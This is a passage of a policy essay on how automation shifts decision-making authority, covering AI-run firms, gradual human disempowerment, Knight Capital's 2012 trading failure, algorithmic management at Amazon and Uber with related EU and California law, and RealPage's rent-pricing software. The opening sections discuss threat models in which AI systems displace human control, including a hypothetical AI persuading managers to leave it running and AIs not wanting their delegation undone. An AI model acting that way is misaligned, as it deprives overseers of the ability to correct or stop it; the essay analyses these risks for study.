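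But the executive at the centre of Patel's firm is itself an AI, and Patel suggests that Google might spend $100 billion a year running it. He concedes in a footnote that the principal-agent problem between the AI managers and outside shareholders would get worse, because the managers would suddenly know everything while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. The board would then resemble the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who accepts proposals she cannot judge.

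The firm would also lose people who might warn the board. A division head can tell a director that the chief executive is wrong, but copies of the chief executive are likely to share the same blind spots. A human executive could gain from the arrangement only by understanding the business well enough to direct the copies. Otherwise, real authority would move to the AI. An executive who could direct the copies would have more power over a company than any executive has today, which might be bad for staff and shareholders but would not be a loss of human control. Patel is only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly as he describes. He also expects the market to keep correcting them, since a firm whose plans are wrong will lose money. This protects shareholders to some extent, but it does not address externalities.

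### When firms no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers a reason why people might be unable to reverse their removal from decisions. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because they earn wages, and they earn wages because their work is useful to somebody. This works even if nobody cares about their welfare.

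People also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and votes. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken these methods as well as the hidden one. A strike achieves little if software can replace the strikers, and a boycott achieves little if the boycotters have hardly any money. This could happen even if no AI seeks power or disobeys its owner, so the usual methods of making individual AI systems follow instructions would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

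According to this argument, competition will put firms that insist on strict human oversight at a disadvantage, and two other pressures also favor automation. First, employers pay taxes on wages and must follow safety and minimum-wage rules, but AI brings few equivalent costs. Second, the expectation of automation can itself erode skills. If a company believes that AI will soon do its accounts, it stops training accountants, and students choose other careers. The resulting shortage makes automation more necessary, and the firm may lose the ability to return decisions to people before it has finished handing them to AI.

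Christiano gave a political reason to expect the same result. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. He said people could not later undo the change because nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want it undone.

But people who lose their wages need not lose their influence. Pensioners do not work, yet companies compete for their custom and politicians for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through shares or public payments. They call this milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which living standards hold up while AI makes more and more of the economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Which of these happens would depend on whether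 governments kept protecting property and paying citizens once they no longer relied on taxing citizens' work, so the case for the worst outcome rests on politics as much as on competition between firms.

### Whether people would resist

*Looking back from 2041*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, is an imagined history of the automated corporation, which they say is not a prediction. Governments and courts remain active in this future. Workers begin by consulting AI, and companies then redesign their work so that software can do it. People watch the automated processes closely for a while, until managing them is automated too. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. By the late 2030s, many slow adopters have gone bankrupt because they could not match their competitors' prices.

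Almost every country in this history still requires directors to be human, but the directors increasingly let AI do their work, so the law preserves little more than their formal authority. But automated firms cause less of the harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run firms they replaced. After scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make suppliers of management software liable if their software helps clients break the law. The main suppliers then refuse such work, but small ones accept it and go bankrupt whenever a client is caught. Regulators also break up monopolies more readily, because dividing an automated company wastes less than dividing a human-run one.

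In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that gradual scenarios generally expect too little opposition. He criticises the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He says that both describe positive feedback, in which each change makes the next one worse, but that real societies also produce negative feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, striking Hollywood writers demanded limits on studios' use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

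He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's ruling party can control how companies use AI, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely. People may also react before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which responses to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

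His evidence does not show that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a brief effect, and that a government which suppresses a revolt may entrench the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. His criticism applies less well to some of the other stories. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, and in one of Critch's versions people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but both writers expect this resistance to fail.

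Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They asked whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it, and answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The disagreement is thus largely about timing. Hollywood writers won contractual limits on AI because the studios still needed writers. Workers have the most leverage before AI can replace them, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. Still, they could use that leverage to win laws or contracts that remain in force later.

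Customers may also slow the change. Lukic and colleagues expect boycotts and political opposition, and think a fully automated insurer might struggle to convince people it would pay their claims. In October 2025 they wrote that no truly AI-only firm existed. BCG's admission of these obstacles is somewhat more credible because it sells advice on adopting AI and has an interest in making the threat seem close.

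### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Share trading is a useful test of this argument because software has outpaced people in it for years. Programs send orders within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to review them, so firms have had to find other ways to stay in control. Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its orders on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, describes what happened.

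Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July it installed new code for a scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted them and had not retested the rest.

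When the market opened, the server responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of smaller ones. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost more than $460 million.

Employees had chances to prevent this. Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raise an alarm or stop the orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Technicians tried to repair the system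 while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

Knight's managers had formal authority over SMARS throughout and could have disconnected it, but they did not understand what it was doing. They regained control within the hour but could not undo the trades. Knight still employed people who knew its systems, and a firm that had lost such people would probably have taken longer. SMARS was also ordinary software with a simple fault. A capable AI that gave its managers plausible reasons to leave it running would be a harder problem, and the Knight case provides no evidence about that.

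The case also counts against the idea that firms gain an advantage by checking less. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode, and within a year Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO. Careless firms lose out to competitors when they bear the losses themselves, but a firm may save money on checks for years before anything goes wrong. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally trading on test data. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems had adequate controls.

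### Limits that work at machine speed

The SEC had already required better safeguards in its market access rule. It adopted the rule in 2010, and the main parts took effect in July 2011. Brokers must have controls that block likely mistakes and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

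Knight broke the rule while believing that it complied. Its compliance staff had listed existing controls without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified in writing that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that the rule required more. The certification did not give Knight a mechanism that could stop the orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

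As a further safeguard, exchanges can halt trading. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. During the fall, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important stock-index future for five seconds. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, found that prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for a committee to decide anything, and the pause worked because people had written the rule beforehand and left a machine to apply it.

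Longer halts do give people time to think. Since 2013, exchanges have paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, they normally halt the whole market for 15 minutes, as they did on four days in March 2020. But halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to value funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. Halts also don't replace limits on each firm. Knight's orders helped to move prices by more than 5% in 75 stocks, fewer than half of those it traded, so a halt that responds to prices would have missed much of the damage.

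Regulators could impose these safeguards because every order must pass through a broker and an exchange. The rules also apply to all brokers, so none can legally gain an advantage by dropping them. This is a serious objection to the claim that governments cannot resist competitive pressure, at least within one country. People regained control by deciding in advance how much a program may risk and having other software enforce the limit, rather than by reviewing each order.

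The method depends on harm that shows up quickly in a number, such as a price or the amount of money at risk. The harm from many company decisions does not show up this way. A company could cap how much its refund software pays out in a day, and the cap would hold however fast the software ran. But the cap would not reveal that the software was denying refunds to customers who were owed them, because each wrongful denial would keep the total further below it.

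## Software that assigns, rates and dismisses workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, discipline or dismiss workers. It need not involve AI; a rule that triggers a warning when someone packs too few boxes an hour also counts. Many firms now leave part of the decision to dismiss a worker to software. A firm that dismisses someone wrongly may never find out, because the worker bears most of the loss and somebody else soon does the job. Firms used algorithmic management years before they had AI agents, so workers, courts and regulators have had time to react.

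### From data to dismissal

Ride-hailing apps and Amazon's warehouses follow roughly the same steps.

| Step | Ride-hailing app | Amazon warehouse | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | The app records trips, locations and ratings. | A handheld scanner logs each item and the gaps between scans. | Managers choose what to record, and passengers rate drivers. |
| Assign work | Software offers trips and calculates fares. | Software directs workers to the next item. | Drivers can turn down a trip. |
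| Judge performance | Software looks for low ratings and signs of fraud. | Software compares each worker's speed with a target. | Managers decide how to set the standard. |
| Warn or suspend | The app can block an account at once. | The system generates a warning. | A warehouse supervisor can override the warning. |
| Remove | The company closes the account. | The system generates a dismissal notice. | Supervisors can override the notice. Uber and its critics disagree about who decides. |

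*FareShare* (2025), which presents a tool for labour organisers, describes how Uber and Lyft dismiss drivers. The companies commonly "deactivate" drivers, or close their accounts, over safety complaints, problems with licences or background checks, and suspected duplicate accounts. Outside firms such as Checkr run the background checks. The companies have no clear thresholds for removal, and a person reviews only some cases. A driver may learn of the decision from a pop-up or a text message.

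Warehouses can measure work in great detail. In a December 2023 decision, France's data protection authority described how Amazon's French warehouses tracked workers through their scanners. One signal flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, because rushing might cause mistakes. Others flagged scanners that had been idle for one to ten minutes, or for more than ten.

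### How common the tools are

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It asked whether their firms used any of 15 software tools, from those that draw up rotas to those that penalise poor performance.

| Share of managers whose firms use a tool to... | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
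|---|---|---|---|
| do any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers surveyed said their firms had at least ten of the algorithmic management tools. The gap between American firms and those in Europe and Japan is widest for the most intrusive tools. In the United States, 55% of firms monitor workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD.

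The headline figures overstate the change because they count a firm as an adopter even if it only uses software to draw up rotas. Across all six countries, only 14% of firms had tools that penalise poor performance, while 23% had tools that reward good performance. The survey also does not show how often the software makes decisions rather than advising on them.

Of the managers who used the tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved. They cited better information, greater speed and more freedom to decide. But 28% had seen cases where it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. Nearly two-thirds reported at least one problem of this kind, although almost 90% said their firms had some safeguard, most often written guidelines.

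More recently, the European Labour Authority and Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, surveyed almost 4,000 people who find work through online platforms. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) reports that 78% had their time tracked and 53% had their screens or keystrokes monitored. The most skilled tasks came with the most intensive control, so such control is not limited to low-paid manual work.

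### Amazon's warehouses

In a 2018 letter, which Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" for productivity without input from supervisors. The lawyer was responding to a complaint that a former employee of a Baltimore warehouse had made to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects the right to organise. The employee said Amazon had dismissed them for legally protected activity. The lawyer said the reason was low productivity, and that Amazon had dismissed hundreds of others at the site for the same reason between August 2017 and September 2018.

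Amazon said it had dismissed roughly 300 workers at a site with about 2,500 full-time employees. If the workforce stayed that size, the company was dismissing about a tenth of it each year for working too slowly. Amazon also said that supervisors could override the process, and it denied that an automatic system dismisses people.

The company's lawyer was answering a claim that managers had singled someone out, so it helped to say that managers had no input. Once the letter was public, it helped to say that they did. Both statements can be true if the software issued the notices and supervisors could cancel them. In that case, a dismissal went ahead unless a supervisor objected, but the number of dismissals does not show how often any did. Letting a notice stand takes no effort, while a supervisor who cancels one has to defend an exception for a worker whom the records show to be slow.

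Amazon later relaxed its measure of gaps in a worker's activity, which it called "time off task". In June 2021 Dave Clark, who ran its retail business, announced that the company would average the measure over a longer period, so one bad hour would count for less.

Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing and has banned quotas that keep people from taking breaks or using the toilet. In 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give this notice at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, saying that it had no fixed quotas and compared workers with their peers. Such comparisons make it harder to say who set the target. Managers chose to measure people this way, but if everyone speeds up for fear of being slowest, the standard rises without any manager raising it.

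In 2021 Spencer Soper of Bloomberg investigated Amazon Flex, a programme in which software rates and removes contractors who deliver parcels in their own cars. Former managers told him that Amazon had expected the software to make mistakes, but had judged that trusting it was cheaper than paying people to investigate wrongful removals, as long as drivers were easy to replace. Amazon called the drivers' complaints anecdotal. If the former managers are right, people at the company knowingly gave up a human check on the software because its errors would harm drivers rather than the company.

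### Uber, Ola and the "symbolic" reviewers

European Union law has required human involvement in such decisions since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids decisions that rely solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company can avoid the ban by having a person take part in the decision, so courts have to decide how much that person must do.

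Four drivers brought this question to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. Uber said that its software, which applied dozens of rules, had only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialist team had then investigated. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq.

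The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the drivers in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked those drivers for their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the reviewers, who worked in Kraków, had spoken to a blocked driver before making a final decision. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in a translation from Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer.

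The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. The interview gave the reviewer a chance to learn something that was not in the software's data, while two reviewers could both sign off using only that data. The court found that Uber had not shown that the Kraków team ever withheld approval, which does not prove that the team approved everything it received. Uber stood by its version of events and told TaxiPoint, a trade publication, that the rulings concerned a few British drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

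In a linked case, drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, wanted to know how it calculated a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" and how it allocated trips. The district court had found in 2021 that Ola's deductions from drivers' pay were automated decisions, as a drivers' union reported in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*. Both companies argued on appeal that explaining their fraud software would reveal trade secrets and help cheats. The appeal court thought complete secrecy was disproportionate, given the harm done by unexplained dismissals and penalties.

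The drivers won but did not immediately get their explanations. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824.99 million, over decisions made with no reviewer at all between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals and is appealing. It also says that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million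 for automating driver suspensions*. That figure excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which also stopped drivers from earning.

The Dutch authority says Uber has since ended the practice, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). So people did regain control of these decisions, but the fine came six years after a French human rights group filed the original complaint for more than 170 drivers, and few drivers could have pursued such a case alone.

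### What the EU now requires of platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with the problem of the symbolic reviewer. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, give those staff the training and authority to override the systems, and not punish them for doing so. This addresses a weakness of Amazon's arrangement, in which a supervisor had the right to object but may have had little reason to.

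Workers also gain a right to written reasons for the most serious decisions. They can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. These rules also protect self-employed people, including the many drivers and couriers who are not legally employees. The rules do not cover ordinary warehouse staff.

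Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A missed deadline hurts workers because directives bind governments, and a driver cannot ordinarily rely on one directly in a claim against a private company. The general protection under the GDPR may also shrink. PPC Land notes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The proposal would let a company decide by software alone even where a person could have made the decision.

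### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first bill on such software, SB 7, in October 2025. HR Dive reported that he shared its author's concern, but thought the bill did not directly address misuse and burdened businesses that used even harmless tools. He signed a narrower bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of the bill's author, described it as the first such law in the United States.

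*SB 947*, a bill reproduced in CalMatters' legislative tracker (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer cannot use it if that person finds it inaccurate or misleading. The employer must also notify the employee that it relied primarily on software, and the employee can ask for a description of the data used in the decision.

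Amendments had weakened the bill considerably. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version would have required the reviewer to investigate independently and barred employers from basing decisions mainly on customer ratings. The final version lets the reviewer corroborate the result with the same data that the software used. If a faulty scanner failed to record half of a worker's items, a reviewer who consulted only the scanner's log would confirm that the worker was slow. This review would be legal unless the reviewer noticed the fault, and it would resemble the one that failed to convince the court in Amsterdam.

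Legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to deactivation. These changes probably exclude ride-hailing drivers, whom Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, generally treats as contractors. Proposition 22 provides for an appeals process for drivers, but in April 2026 a drivers' organisation sued Uber for allegedly not offering one, as Wallace (2026) reported in *USA*.

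Employers face a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which is small compared with what a large firm would spend on careful investigations. The law partly makes up for this by letting public prosecutors sue and by putting the burden of proof on the employer. Once somebody shows that software contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The drivers in Amsterdam won largely because Uber could not prove a similar point.

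### Whether executives gained what supervisors lost

Software has taken some decisions away from supervisors. When supervisors judged for themselves whether someone was working hard enough, they could overlook a slow week if the worker's child was ill. If software has already generated a warning, they have to override it to do the same. Hillis's clerk, who could once ignore a senseless policy, lost discretion in much the same way.

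But the discretion may have passed to head office rather than to a machine. Head office chose what to measure and what should happen to people who fell short, and it can now apply those choices at every site without relying on supervisors. Software that records every scan also gives senior managers information that only the supervisor used to have, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms it moves real authority upwards.

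Events at both companies support this second interpretation. Amazon's executives changed how the company measured idle time when they wanted to, and Uber ended its automatic removals, if the Dutch regulator is right. Neither change would have been possible if nobody at the top controlled the software. Many of the OECD's managers said that the tools gave them more freedom to decide, which complicates this interpretation. But they were describing their own jobs, and most of their firms did not use software to penalise anyone. Supervisors may well gain freedom when software helps with the rota, but they lose it if they have to deliver automatic warnings.

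Executives can nevertheless control a rule without knowing much about its results. An executive who sets a minimum rating for drivers decides that some will lose their income, without knowing which ones or whether their passengers rated them fairly. To find out, a company has to talk to the drivers and count how often its reviewers change the outcome. If Uber had no such count to give the court, its managers may not have had one either.

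Executives would also have less control if software worked out its own grounds for dismissal. They can lower a minimum rating because it is an explicit rule. A system that had learned from past dismissals which workers to remove might have no such number to change, and the company's main remaining choice would be whether to keep using it.

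## Rents set through shared pricing software

Amazon and Uber wrote the rules that their software applied, but many American landlords took their prices from an outside company, RealPage. Its software calculated rents partly from competing landlords' confidential data, though each landlord kept the right to charge a different rent. The US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025, alleging that the companies had replaced competition with coordination. The fullest account of the software is the amended complaint reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The two sides settled its allegations before any trial, but the complaint quotes many of RealPage's own documents.

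### From competitors' leases to a daily price

RealPage's main pricing products were YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which worked in much the same way. For a building that used either one, the daily cycle had five steps:

- Every night, RealPage collected details of the building's leases, including the rent after discounts, the length of each lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. It also held data from customers of its other products, and in total could see more than 16 million apartments.
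- The software forecast vacancies and applications for each floor plan, such as one-bedroom apartments of a certain size, and checked whether leasing was on track.
- It compared the building's rents with those of similar buildings nearby. If competitors' rents had risen, it recommended an increase even when the building's own supply and demand were in balance.
- It estimated how many leases the landlord would gain or lose at each possible rent, and recommended a price for the floor plan.
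- Once the landlord had settled that price, the software calculated a rent for each apartment, move-in date and lease length.

Competitors' data could affect the last step even if the landlord had rejected the recommendation. An optional setting raised the rent on leases that would end when many competing apartments were due to become vacant, and it never lowered a rent.

RealPage also wrote rules favouring higher prices, which it called guardrails. The software would not recommend a rent below roughly the lowest at comparable buildings, but it could recommend one above the highest. When it predicted that a landlord would miss its target for filling apartments, a "revenue protection" mode reduced the target instead of cutting the rent. Customers could not turn this mode off. In June 2023 a landlord with many empty apartments complained that "something in your model is broken". RealPage replied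 that the software predicted more revenue from leasing fewer apartments at higher rents.

### What it took to refuse

Each morning, a building manager could accept the recommended price, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. She could accept many recommendations at once, but had to refuse them one by one and give a business reason each time. RealPage told managers that preferring another price was not enough, and that the reason should be a factor the software could not account for, such as nearby construction.

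A RealPage pricing adviser then reviewed the refusal. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's boss. The manager had the right to decide but had to justify rejecting a proposal, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's variant with a loss-making project, the subordinate has to justify the proposal.

Landlords could also skip the morning review. An automatic-acceptance setting approved any change within certain limits, by default 3% a day and 8% a week. With a variant called partial acceptance, a landlord whose daily limit was 4% would raise the rent by 4% if the software recommended 5%. These limits restrain a sudden jump more than a steady climb, since increases of 8% a week would add 36% in four weeks. RealPage wrote in its training material that it wanted customers to let the setting run with "very wide parameters". If a landlord did not want the setting, advisers were to suggest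 switching it on with a limit of zero, so that the advisers would later only have to argue for a higher limit.

RealPage called the claims against it false and misleading, and said that landlords set their own rents and were free to reject its recommendations, according to ABC News' *Justice Department accuses RealPage of violating antitrust laws*. Landlords did have that formal authority, but in practice some authority moved from building managers to their bosses, which landlords often wanted. One landlord agreed with RealPage that the process usefully stopped managers from acting on emotion. More authority moved to RealPage, because a boss who had to settle a dispute over a recommendation could not see the competitors' leases behind it. Some landlords employed their own pricing specialists instead of using RealPage's advisers, but RealPage required these specialists to take its course and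 pass its exam.

It is harder to tell how often landlords did what the software recommended. The economists Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, cite a ProPublica report that managers accepted 80 to 90% of recommended rents. The Department of Justice gives lower figures for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023:

| Final price compared with the recommendation | Share of prices |
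|---|---|
| Within 1%, which RealPage counted as acceptance | 40–50% |
| Within 2.5% | nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | more than 85% |

None of these figures is a good measure of the software's influence on rents. Rents rarely change much overnight, so a manager who ignored the software and left the rent unchanged would often have ended up within 5% of its recommendation. But a manager who rejected a recommended increase might be keeping a rent that months of earlier recommendations had produced. A better measure is the difference between actual rents and what landlords would have charged without the software.

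### The effect on rents and vacancies

Calder-Wang and Kim attempted this comparison using rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. They searched old surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies used pricing software and when they adopted it.

Shared pricing software could raise a landlord's profits in two ways. It could adjust rents faster when demand changed, or it could choose the rents that maximised the combined profits of everyone using it. A landlord who raises the rent while acting alone risks losing tenants to the building across the street. That risk matters less if the same software sets rents for both buildings and counts their profits together, because the second building's gain offsets some of the first one's loss.

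The evidence supports both explanations, that the software helps landlords adjust rents faster and that it props rents up. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged less than comparable landlords without it and filled more apartments, which would not have happened if the software only propped up rents. During the recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies. But they also charged more and had more vacancies in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software. Faster adjustment alone cannot explain that pattern, although unobserved differences in local costs could.

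To separate coordination from costs, Calder-Wang and Kim built a statistical model of renters' choices in ten cities and tested whether the data fitted better if landlords using the same software maximized their joint profit or if each maximized its own. For 2009 to 2017, the joint-profit assumption fitted better, both among users of YieldStar and among users of Lease Rent Options (LRO), a competing product that RealPage bought in December 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, when RealPage owned both products, the test could not distinguish full coordination from competition.

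Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added $24.90 a month to the rent charged by the average user in 2019. Across about 4.2 million apartments, this comes to $105 million a month, or about $1.25 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. The estimate rises to $53.10 a month if all of RealPage's customers act together. They used the larger estimate as the headline figure in a talk at a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026, where they also warned that their results were "not forensic evidence of collusion".

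The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that these algorithms cost affected renters $70 a month in 2023, or 4% of rent. The national total was $3.8 billion, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

The council's method starts from how strongly renters react to prices. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses 4.79% of its demand, but if every building does so, each loses only 1.93%, because renters have fewer places to go. The council assumed that the loss for the software's users falls between these two figures, depending on their share of the market. If they have a fifth of the market, they lose about 4.2% of demand for each 1% increase. Under the textbook pricing formula, in which rent equals cost × *ε*/(*ε*−1) and *ε* is this percentage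 loss, their most profitable rent is 3.7% higher than if each acted alone.

The council's estimate relies on Calder-Wang and Kim's study, so it does not independently confirm their result. *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) explains that the council assumed landlords were coordinating, citing an earlier version of the study, and took both of the percentages it used from that version. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised the percentages to 3.26 and 1.30, so the same method would now give a different estimate. RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it.

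RealPage also says its use of confidential data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025) reports the company's argument that tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent. A landlord who saw only advertisements might therefore overestimate market rents. The recession results fit this account better than the neighbourhood results.

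Economists also disagree about what high rents and empty apartments prove. In an article for PYMNTS, a trade publication, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol point out that a landlord may sensibly leave an apartment empty while waiting for a better tenant. They think the fixed number of apartments could explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is small. A nearly full building cannot take in many of its neighbour's tenants, so the two owners have less to gain from coordinating. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) note that sharing information can change prices even without collusion, and they try to separate the two effects.

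Together, the studies make a moderate increase in rents plausible, but the estimated size depends heavily on the model used. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end before RealPage introduced AIRM in 2020.

### Settlements and new laws

Renters began suing RealPage and its customers in October 2022. American courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, but weigh the harms and benefits of less clear-cut arrangements. The federal court in Tennessee chose to weigh harms and benefits in the renters' cases. One of its reasons was the landlords' "incomplete delegation to the algorithm", according to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026). So the right to refuse a recommendation helped the landlords in court, even if many seldom used it.

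The renters' case ended in settlements of nearly $360 million, which the court approved in October 2026 (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants deny wrongdoing. The money is for people who rented apartments priced with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. If Calder-Wang and Kim's lower estimate is right, the settlements for this seven-year period equal less than four months of the extra rent.

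The federal government settled with RealPage in November 2025, without a fine or a finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the main terms:

- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent.
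- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and do not come from current leases.
- Each landlord must set its own limits for automatic acceptance, and the limits must be the same for increases and decreases.
- RealPage may not obstruct landlords who want to override a price, or reward them for accepting one.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

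The settlement's terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four. RealPage agreed to follow them while the court decided whether to approve the settlement.

Greystar, the largest American apartment manager, settled in August 2025 and agreed not to use pricing software that relies on competitors' confidential data. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed in 2026 to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Another landlord, Willow Bridge, later reached a deal with the Justice Department, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*.

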